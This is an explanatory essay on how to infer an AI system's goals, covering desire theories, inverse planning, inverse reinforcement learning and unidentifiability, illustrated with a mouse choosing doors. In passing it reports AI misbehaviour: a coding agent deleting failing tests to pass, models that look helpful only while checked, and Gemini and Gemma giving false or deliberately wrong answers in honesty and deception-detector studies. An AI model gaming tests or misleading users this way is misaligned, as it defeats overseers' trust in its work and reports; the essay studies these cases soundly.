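# Inferring an AI System's Goals, and How General an Attributed Goal Can Be

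## What it means to say that a system has a goal

A goal attribution is the claim that a system has a certain goal. People often make such claims about one another (she went to the shop because she wanted milk) and about animals, and increasingly about artificial intelligence. A player may say that a chess program wants to keep its rook. A researcher may say that a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, wants its users' approval. These claims are meant to explain or predict what the system does. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what would make them true, and machine learning researchers now face the practical question of how to find out whether they are.

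Prediction matters most in situations where nobody has yet observed the system. A list of what a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software by itself) did in trials does not settle what it will do with a company's live database. Attributing goals also helps explain incidents. Suppose that an agent is told to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests that fail. If it wanted a passing score, deleting them made sense, and it will do similar things again. If it wanted a working program and thought those tests were obsolete, better information would fix the problem. Developers also need attributions to judge whether training worked, since a system that has learned to be helpful and one that has learned to look helpful can behave alike while someone is checking. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that much of the discussion of AI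 safety simply assumes that the systems have goals and a view of how to reach them.

A mouse facing four doors can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Door 1 has cheese behind it, door 2 has some other food, and doors 3 and 4 have nothing. Every morning so far, the mouse has gone through door 1.

### Policies, rewards, utilities, preferences and desires

The mouse's *policy* is the rule that specifies what the mouse does in every situation, or how likely it is to take each action. It might include "with the doors in this arrangement, take door 1" and "with a cat in the room, stay put". A policy covers situations that never arise as well as those that do, so an observer sees only a small part of it. A policy also doesn't include reasons, so two mice could share one even if one mouse is after cheese and the other turns left out of habit.

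A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the system's task is to make the total as large as possible over time. The experimenter could write one that gives 1 for each bite of cheese and 0 for everything else. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with such scores, engineers often write the reward function themselves. Knowing the reward function isn't enough to know the trained system's goal, because the function is part of the training procedure and the system may have learned to pursue something else. For example, a mouse whose trainer always put the cheese behind door 1 may have learned to want door 1.

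A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, whereas reward accumulates step by step. A *preference* only compares options. For example, a mouse might prefer cheese to other food, and other food to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) with the basic result that a large enough set of pairwise preferences fixes how strong each preference is, provided that the agent is minimally rational. This works when the options include gambles. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of cheese at 1, since the choice of scale is arbitrary. If the mouse is indifferent between the other food for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, then the other food has a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

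A *desire* has one object, while a preference has two, so a mouse can prefer a mild shock to a strong one without desiring either. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Even with it, the theory has difficulty with some cases. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who does not want to double-fault, but whose belief that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault causes him to serve that way.

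Rivals to the action-based theory of desire tie desire to pleasure, to an impression that something is good, or to learning. On the learning theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. These theories will mostly give the same answers about what mice desire, but they may give different answers for language models. The action-based theory is the easiest to apply to models, if only because a model's actions are simple to record and any pleasures it may have are not.

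### Why belief and desire come as a pair

In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker deliberately defined desire and belief in terms of each other, and Goldstein and Levinstein quote his definitions. In plain words, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's other beliefs, were true.

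An observer sees the mouse go through door 1. Perhaps it wants cheese and believes that there is cheese behind the door. Perhaps it wants the other food and has mixed up the doors. It might have eaten already, want an empty room to sleep in, and believe that door 1 leads to one. Almost any desire fits the choice when combined with a suitable belief, and vice versa. An observer who already knows the belief or the desire can work out the other, but one who knows neither can't work out either from the choice alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson accordingly explained an action by its "primary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as a pairing of a belief with a desire or some similar attitude.

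People get out of the circle by making assumptions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) assumes that a system believes the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. He also assumes that it desires what it ought to desire, which includes basic desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and desires for whatever it believes is the best means to those. A false belief or a self-destructive desire then needs a special explanation. If the mouse has sniffed at every door each morning, the observer may suppose that it knows what lies behind them, and its choice of door 1 becomes evidence about what it wants. That evidence is unreliable if the mouse is forgetful, and so is evidence from a carefully staged test if the language model being tested believed it was fiction.

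### What would make an attribution true

Dennett's assumptions belong to the *intentional stance*, which he contrasts with two other ways of predicting what an object will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works out what the object is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when she foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further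 its goals. These predictions are often imprecise, but they can be useful even to an observer who knows nothing about the agent's brain. In a typical chess position, for example, assuming that a player wants to win may narrow her many legal moves to half a dozen.

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if saying so explains its behaviour well. Dennett considers his version compatible with realism because, although anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, how well it works is an objective fact. His example of an attribution that explains badly is the claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the attribution adds no predictive power. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries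 or Like Librarians?*, give explicit criteria for a good explanation. It must make accurate predictions, make them across a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently, and make them easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" does badly on range, since nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" does better, since it also implies that she will not want more after several cups and may well want another tomorrow, and it is far easier to use than atomic physics.

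Davidson came to a related position from the study of language. His teacher W. V. Quine had imagined a translator working out an unknown language from only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings, and had argued that no single translation would be the correct one. Davidson developed this scenario into what he called radical interpretation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts. On his account, desires are states of the whole organism, which has them because its behaviour as a whole makes sense under general principles of interpretation, such as the principle that its means should suit its ends. Interpretationists of either kind take behaviour as their evidence, as much of it and in as varied circumstances as possible. They do not require a particular neuron or circuit or, as Lederman and Mahowald stress, consciousness.

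*Representationalism*, whose best-known defenders are Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent something and play the right causal role. A representationalist therefore looks for evidence inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained small separate programs called probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model carried information about the board, and a board position is something a belief could be about. To have a desire, a system would need an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it, so that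 altering the state alters what the system pursues. Dretske would also look at learning, because he held that a creature's desires determine which events reinforce its behaviour. If cheese makes the mouse repeat what it has just done and other food does not, that counts in favour of a desire for cheese.

The two views differ when two goals fit everything the mouse does or would ever do. A representationalist can hold that one of them is the real goal and that the observer has yet to find it. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, and that in some cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which desires an agent has. For language models, Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has the easier task, because behavioural evidence is scarcer than it is for humans but researchers can inspect every internal state. They also think instability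 is potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to a model. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour substantially, which is hard to reconcile with a single, constant set of desires. They offer two replies, neither of which is established. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour.

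An investigator has reason to want both behavioral and internal evidence. Predicting a system's behavior accurately in ordinary circumstances doesn't explain why the pattern should continue in unusual ones, and a representation that a probe detects may have no effect on what the system does.

### Desires about desires

The desires discussed so far have been for things like cheese. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will drew attention to desires about other desires. Course notes on the paper from Pomona College define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between second-order desires and volitions with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients'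 craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to act on it. An unwilling addict has the craving and wants it not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He puts all non-human animals in that class, including the mouse, and regards second-order volitions as essential to being a person.

Frankfurt is concerned with desires about one's own desires. The goals that people attribute to AI systems more often concern someone else's desires, so a wider definition is more useful here. A *higher-order desire* is any desire whose content refers to desires, the holder's own or another's. A father who wants his daughter to want to read has one. So would an assistant that wanted its user to get whatever the user wants. Frankfurt's conclusions about persons do not carry over to this wider class, since a wanton could want to satisfy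 someone else without caring which of its own desires moved it.

Higher-order desires are easy to confuse with *generic* ones, which have no particular subject matter. The father's desire is higher-order but specific, since it concerns reading. Wanting to do whatever one is asked is generic but need not be higher-order, because people sometimes ask for things they do not want. The assistant's desire that its user get whatever the user wants is both, and the desire for cheese is neither. The distinction affects how an observer can gather evidence. An observer can test a specific desire by varying its subject matter, such as cheese or reading, but a generic desire takes its subject matter from the situation and can look like a different desire each time.

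### Describing a goal too narrowly or too broadly

An observer who is sure that the mouse has a goal must still decide how to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. This description doesn't specify whether she would be satisfied to have a cup without drinking it, or to drink one someday. If she wants to drink one soon, it still doesn't specify whether stale tea or tea with arsenic in it would count. An observer can likewise describe the mouse's goal at different levels of *granularity*, or detail, as getting cheese, getting food, or staying alive.

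One error is an *overfitted attribution*, a goal defined so closely around the recorded behaviour that it predicts nothing new. Saying that the mouse wants to eat this very piece of cheese, behind door 1, at eight in the morning fits the record perfectly but predicts nothing about the day when the cheese is behind door 3. The opposite error is a *vacuous attribution*, a goal that nearly any behaviour would satisfy, so observing behaviour cannot support it. If the observer says that the mouse wants to be somewhere, the mouse could satisfy that goal by going to any of the doors or by sitting still. Saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is has a similar fault. The extreme case is a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, which makes every policy equally good.

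The descriptions in between make different predictions. Without the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to choose door 2 over doors 3 and 4, while a mouse that wants food will choose door 2. A mouse that wants to stay alive will also choose door 2, unless there is a cat behind it.

Asking a language model what its goal is may not settle the question, because the goal it states may be more precise than whatever drives its behavior. Dennett argues that language makes people declare desires more exact than any they had, as when a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

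Variety in a system's circumstances is a better guide to its goal, as Dennett's thermostat shows. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its goal about warmth, even though it seems natural to say that it wants the room to be warm. If the thermostat could also see, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, progressively fewer descriptions of its goal would fit. A mouse that meets the same four doors every morning, with cheese always behind door 1, is still rather like the simple thermostat, because "it wants cheese" and "it wants to go through door 1" fit its behaviour equally well until somebody moves the cheese.

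## Inferring desires and rewards from actions

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese from behind door 1 to behind door 3 overnight and removes the other food. In the morning the mouse goes through door 1 as usual and finds nothing. It may have wanted cheese and made a mistake, or it may not have cared which room it entered. To judge which is more likely, an observer has to consider what the mouse believed. *Inverse planning* is a method for doing this with numbers.

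### Inverse planning step by step

In planning, an agent chooses an action based on its beliefs and desires. Inverse planning works backward from an observed action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it as an account of how people understand one another in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and tested it at length in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They present inverse planning as a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance.

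The observer first lists candidate desires and beliefs. She gives each desire-belief pair a prior probability, which is how likely she thought the pair was before she saw the mouse move.

She then works out how likely each pair makes each action. A perfectly rational agent would always take the best action available, but real agents slip, so researchers usually assume a *softmax* rule (also called Boltzmann choice):

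probability of action a = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U(b)) over every available action b

Here U(a) is how good action a looks to an agent with that belief and that desire, and β is how reliably the agent picks what looks best. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Suppose a mouse wants cheese and believes it is behind one of four doors. The mouse gives that door a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0, and β is about 3.3. Since exp(3.3) is about 27 and exp(0) is 1, the mouse picks that door with probability 27/30, or 0.9, and each of the others with probability 1/30. A mouse that is indifferent to cheese gives all four doors the same utility, so it picks each with probability 0.25.

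Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies the prior probability of each pair by the probability of the observed action given that pair, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

In the 2009 experiments, people watched an animated figure move through a simple maze and judged which object it was heading for. Baker and colleagues modelled the figure as an agent that incurs a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. The penalty is larger for diagonal steps because they are longer, and standing still carries the same penalty as a straight step. A detour is therefore evidence against any goal that the figure could have reached more directly. Some participants judged the goal while the figure was still moving, some judged afterwards where it had been heading earlier, and some predicted where it would go next. The researchers compared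 versions of the model in which the goal could change midway, the agent could have a subgoal along the route, or observers relied only on the latest movements. They concluded that people's inferences in these mazes were approximately rational, and that people were flexible about what kind of goal they attributed.

That is evidence about human observers, and an observer who reasons this way can still be wrong about an unfamiliar kind of agent. The models also included the simplifying assumption that the figure could see the entire maze and therefore always had true beliefs.

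### When the cheese has moved

The mouse may not know that the cheese is now behind door 3. Suppose the observer knows that the mouse still believes the cheese is behind door 1, perhaps because it was asleep in a sealed box when the experimenter moved the cheese. The observer starts by giving "wants cheese" and "indifferent" a probability of 50% each. A mouse that wants cheese would pick door 1 with probability 0.9, and an indifferent one would pick it with probability 0.25. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.125. When the mouse picks door 1, the probability that it wants cheese therefore rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125), or 78%, even though there is no cheese behind that door.

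If she knows that the mouse watched the move through a window and so has a correct belief, the same choice is evidence against it wanting cheese. A mouse that wanted cheese would have picked door 1 with a probability of only 1/30, so her probability that this mouse wants cheese falls to 12%.

Often the observer doesn't know what the mouse believes. If the two beliefs are equally likely, whatever the mouse wants, she has four pairs to consider:

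| Desire and belief | Prior | Probability of picking door 1 | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, thinks it is behind door 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 63% |
| Wants cheese, knows it is behind door 3 | 25% | 1/30 | 2% |
| Indifferent, thinks it is behind door 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 17% |
| Indifferent, knows it is behind door 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 17% |

She ends up assigning a probability of 65% to "wants cheese". The choice also raises her probability that the belief was outdated from 50% to 80%.

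So one action, with one prior about desires, can support anything from 12% to 78%, depending only on the evidence about beliefs. More observations of the same kind would not remove the problem, but an observation in which she knows what the mouse believes would help. Suppose she starts at 65% and lets the mouse sniff at each door the next morning, with the cheese still behind door 3. The probability of "wants cheese" rises to 87% if the mouse picks door 3 and drops to 20% if it picks door 1 again.

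We can also use what we know about someone's desires to infer their beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Anyone who already knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to think he mistook the can for something else, such as tuna.

The results also depend on which candidates are on the list, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations the observer includes. Suppose the observer adds a mouse that likes door 1 and picks it with probability 0.9 whatever is behind it. If all three candidates start equally probable and the observer knows the belief is outdated, "wants cheese" ends at 44% instead of 78%.

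### Missing evidence about what language models believe

Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so a zoologist can usually guess what an animal wants and then work out what it believes from its actions. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an observer of a language model often knows only its actions, and not its beliefs or desires.

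They also find that a model's beliefs, as far as anyone can tell, change easily with the text it receives. In one test, they gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini then said that it was Qwen. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, because they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim without convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its training. An observer who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would call the claim a lie and look for a motive. The researchers also considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, but they point out that telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This is some evidence against mere obedience, though an obedient model might also treat "pretend"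 as an instruction that it can drop when asked.

Other prompts seem not to change the model's beliefs. In one scenario from MASK, a test set other researchers built to measure honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks whether any documents have been compromised. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure, and described the agent's posture and steady voice as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues told models in such scenarios to stop roleplaying, the models nearly always went back to describing themselves as Gemini. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like these, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher. So the false assurance may come from a desire to mislead the President and a belief that he is there, or from a desire to write what the user asked for and a belief that it is fiction.

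In a third case, the researchers asked a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B, a multiple-choice question about viruses. They told it to reply with a single letter and said that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would have had good reason to leave that out. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was trying both to refuse and to follow the format, though they allow that it might have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to keep quiet about it.

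Researchers can try to plant a belief in a model by training it on many invented documents in which some false claim is true. According to Smith and colleagues, a study by Slocum and others found that this works in some cases and fails in others, especially when the claim is implausible. Experimenters therefore have to check whether the model acquired the belief, which raises the same difficulties as checking for any other belief. Models that act as well as talk may be easier to interpret. For example, a coding agent might say a file is useless and then carefully copy it, which is evidence a chatbot has no opportunity to give. But any one action in a real task also has more possible explanations, so using real tasks only partly solves the problem.

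### Desires that the observer proposes

Inverse planning needs someone to supply a list of candidate desires. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, make this an explicit part of their method, which needs no access to an agent's program or reward function. They record what the agent does, reduce each situation to a short description, such as "holding soup and facing the serving hatch", and count how often each action and each new situation follows. The resulting network of situations and probabilities is the *policy graph*.

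The observer now proposes a desire by naming some situations and the action that would fulfil it there. The observer first tests the proposal by measuring how often the agent gets into such a situation and how often it then takes the action. The researchers tried this on programs that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. They proposed that the agents desired to start a pot, to add onions to one already begun, and to serve soup. In a layout that favours specialising, one agent never served soup when it could have, but did the other two things fairly often. Another agent in that layout was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires, so the proposed desires explained none of its behaviour.

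When the agent is further from fulfilling a desire, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the strength of its intention as the probability that it will fulfil the desire from its current situation. In one situation, the intention to serve soup had a strength of 0.82. The observer sets a "commitment threshold" and attributes an intention only if its strength is above that threshold. With a low threshold, she can explain more of what the agent does, but she will more often attribute intentions that the agent doesn't carry out.

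The method's advantage is that it can rule out a proposed desire. Its weakness is that its measure of an intention's strength doesn't separate what the agent is inclined to do from what its surroundings allow. A mouse in a corridor that leads only to the cheese room will score highly on "intends to enter the cheese room", whatever it wants. The researchers also acknowledge that a graph built from observed frequencies can't show what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it rarely or never took. That would require a causal model.

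### Inverse reinforcement learning

Another approach considers every possible reward function instead of a short list. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers often want the reward because it describes a task more briefly than the policy does and can carry over to new surroundings. For example, "get to the cheese" still applies when the doors have moved, whereas "turn left" may not.

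Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent receives a reward R(s) for being in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let M be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let N be the corresponding table for taking some other action instead. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every such action and in every state,

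(M − N)(I − γM)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The part (I − γM)⁻¹R is the same as R + γMR + γ²M²R and so on. This is the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, plus the one after that, which makes it the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps to its policy. Multiplying by M gives the expected value of the next state if the agent does as usual, and multiplying by N gives the expected value if it deviates once and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore says that no single deviation would have been an improvement.

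Suppose each door leads to a room where the mouse stays for good, and the mouse's policy is to take door 1. With γ at 0.9, a room that gives a reward of r at every step is worth r ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10r. The condition then requires only that the reward in room 1 be at least as high as the reward in each of the other three rooms. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), (10, 9, 9, 9), (1, 0.6, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −5), listed in room order, all satisfy it. A reward that is the same everywhere also satisfies it, and makes every policy optimal.

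For some purposes, the choice among these reward functions does not matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a procedure for learning a skill by inferring a reward function from an expert's behavior. They proved that the learner would perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovered the expert's reward function. That may be enough for an engineer who wants a car that drives like a good driver, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know the driver's goals.

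### What new environments can and cannot settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward. *Unidentifiability* means that several goals fit all the evidence equally well.

*Representational* unidentifiability comes from how people write rewards down. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change what the agent should do in any environment. For example, (10, 9, 9, 9) is (1, 0, 0, 0) with 9 added to each value. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or in cents, and they suggest rescaling every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They also count the constant reward as a case of representational unidentifiability, because no number of experiments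 can exclude it.

*Experimental* unidentifiability arises because the observer has not seen the agent in enough environments. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0, 0) differ in whether the mouse likes what is in room 2. The observer will never learn this by watching it take door 1 every morning, but might by locking door 1. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square y that some of its paths cross. Moving the walls shows that y does attract it. Another maze shows that it will settle for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives the observer some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

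An experimenter who could arrange the environment freely could remove experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The same method is used to derive utilities from preferences over gambles. If room 2 is worth 0.6 to the mouse, it will prefer room 2 to a 50% chance of room 1, but it will take a 75% chance of room 1 over room 2. It will also take a 62.5% chance, but not a 56.25% chance. These four choices place the value between 0.5625 and 0.625. Because the experimenter can test many states in one environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number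 of states.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. When they used a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it got most wrong. Choosing several mazes, each based on what the earlier ones revealed, is mathematically guaranteed to do nearly as well as any strategy could, given slightly more experiments.

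All this assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its reward stays the same across environments, and that the observer has chosen the right states. If she records only which room the mouse is in, she cannot infer a reward that depends on cheese.

An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, provided that the mistakes follow a known rule. A mouse that never makes mistakes shows only that it ranks room 1 above room 2. A softmax mouse also shows by how much, because the logarithm of the ratio between its two choice probabilities equals β times the difference in utility. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that randomise in a similar way (known as entropy regularisation). They show that observing such an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about its reward. But the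 inference can fail if the assumed rule is wrong. People's mistakes are often systematic, and a method that treats them as random will tend to infer that someone who makes the same mistake every day wants the result.

### Many planners and many rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer who doesn't know how an agent departs from rationality can learn nothing about its reward from behaviour alone. This holds even if she knows the agent's complete policy. Observing the agent in new environments wouldn't help her, because she could already predict what it would do in all of them.

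They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. It contains all the agent's intelligence and all its biases. The observer's task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function that together produce it. For any reward function whatever, some planner will do the job, if only one that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy regardless. One can describe the mouse that keeps taking door 1 as:

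- a mouse that wants cheese, plans fairly well and has an outdated memory
- a mouse that wants nothing and has fixed responses to every situation
- a perfectly rational mouse whose only reward is for doing, in each situation, exactly what it does
- a perfectly irrational mouse that hates everything it does and always picks the worst option by its own lights

The softmax rule has a small version of this problem because it depends only on the product of β and U. A mouse that loves cheese and has a β of 3.3 behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and has a β of −3.3. Similarly, a mouse that loves cheese but chooses at random behaves like one that doesn't care about cheese.

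Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three descriptions, even though they seem silly. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running any pair that fits produces the policy, so a few extra lines turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The program for a pair that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three silly pairs. For example, "wants nothing and does this" is hardly longer than "does this". The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits could be.

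The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy does not contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's desires would have to include how far the digits distorted each price and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. These judgements also vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and in one person over time, so it is hard to see how a short program could derive them from the policy.

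Even if the sensible pair of planner and reward were the simplest, reversing both the reward and the planner's attitude to it would add only two minus signs and leave the policy unchanged. The explanation that a mouse wants cheese and pursues it imperfectly is therefore almost exactly as simple as the explanation that it wants to avoid cheese and is correspondingly bad at avoiding it. A robot trying to help the mouse would need to know which explanation is true.

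In an informal version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider flips it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. Seeing the agent's entire program isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

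### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann state some of the limits themselves. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name. They reply that this would not be a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also informally conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, which they support with examples but do not prove. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, adds that the proof applies to one measure of simplicity and does not clearly extend to the methods that machine learning engineers use to keep their models simple. He still thinks it suggests that those methods would fail too.

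The conjecture is also about human beings. A designed system may have a sensible split between reward and planner that is short to describe and already known. The programmers of a traditional chess program wrote the part that scores positions separately from the part that searches through moves, so an observer can read off the reward and the planner. Developers did not write trained language models in two separate parts like this.

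Readers of the post objected that a few obvious assumptions would rule out the silly pairs. One said that he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, whereas if he had been perfectly irrational he would have stabbed himself, so that theory must be wrong. Armstrong answered that such examples eliminate some candidates but leave a vast number of others, and that supplying enough examples to eliminate them all would amount to writing out the right answer by hand. The reader replied that if each simple test removes a large share of the harmful candidates, a modest number of tests might be good enough. Neither had a worked-out set of assumptions to try, so the exchange did not settle how many are needed.

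Another reader proposed requiring the planner to be much better than chance at obtaining the reward and quick to compute. This rules out the mouse that hates everything it does. But the same reader noticed that it introduces new errors, because it tends to treat simple things that are useful for many purposes as the final goal. De Font-Reaulx has a similar complaint about IRL. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu, but a program that observes her may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She values the vaccine only for reducing her risk. If she rates having the flu at −100 and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, it is worth 15 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing, but a program that had inferred a reward for being vaccinated would still predict that she would get the vaccine.

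People constantly work out what other people want, and often get it right. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, which they call "normative assumptions". Observing behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, since all the pairs fit the behaviour. On this reading, the result shows that inverse planning's conclusions depend on such assumptions, but does not refute the method. The observer of the mouse got her 78% by assuming a softmax rule with a positive β and considering two desires that people find natural in a mouse. Shared assumptions like these have worked fairly well for humans and animals, but there is little evidence yet on whether they suit language models.

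Another objection in the same discussion is the reader's philosophical point that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward, no split is the true one, and some are just more useful. An interpretationist can accept this. By her standards the three silly descriptions do badly, because each just relabels the complete list of the mouse's behaviour, and nobody could use it to predict anything without consulting the list. A representationalist would look inside the mouse instead. If one internal state tracks where the cheese is and another determines whether the mouse heads for it, that is evidence against the theory that the mouse has only fixed responses, even though the theory predicts the same behaviour. The argument about simplicity doesn't address this evidence, since it compares pairs only by their length and the policy they produce. But interpreting internal evidence also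 requires assumptions, in particular about what makes a state count as a desire for cheese and not an aversion to it.

### What recovering a language model's objective could mean

In theory, language models are good subjects for IRL. The state is the text so far, the action is the reply, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the probability of any reply to any prompt, which is more complete access to a policy than psychologists have ever had with a mouse.

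Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If the training fully succeeds, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward for the reply and τ is the strength of the penalty. This is a softmax rule weighted by the old probabilities, and an observer who has both models can use it to infer differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, in units of τ. Suppose that a polite reply and a rude reply to the same prompt each had a probability of 0.2 before training, and that they have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05 afterwards. The two replies were equally likely before training, and the polite one is now 8 times as likely, so its reward must be higher by τ ln 8, or about 2.1τ.

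The calculation gives only differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward for every reply to one prompt would leave the trained model unchanged, so the observer can't tell whether a good reply to one question earned more than a good reply to another. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal result, so the calculated differences partly reflect where it stopped.

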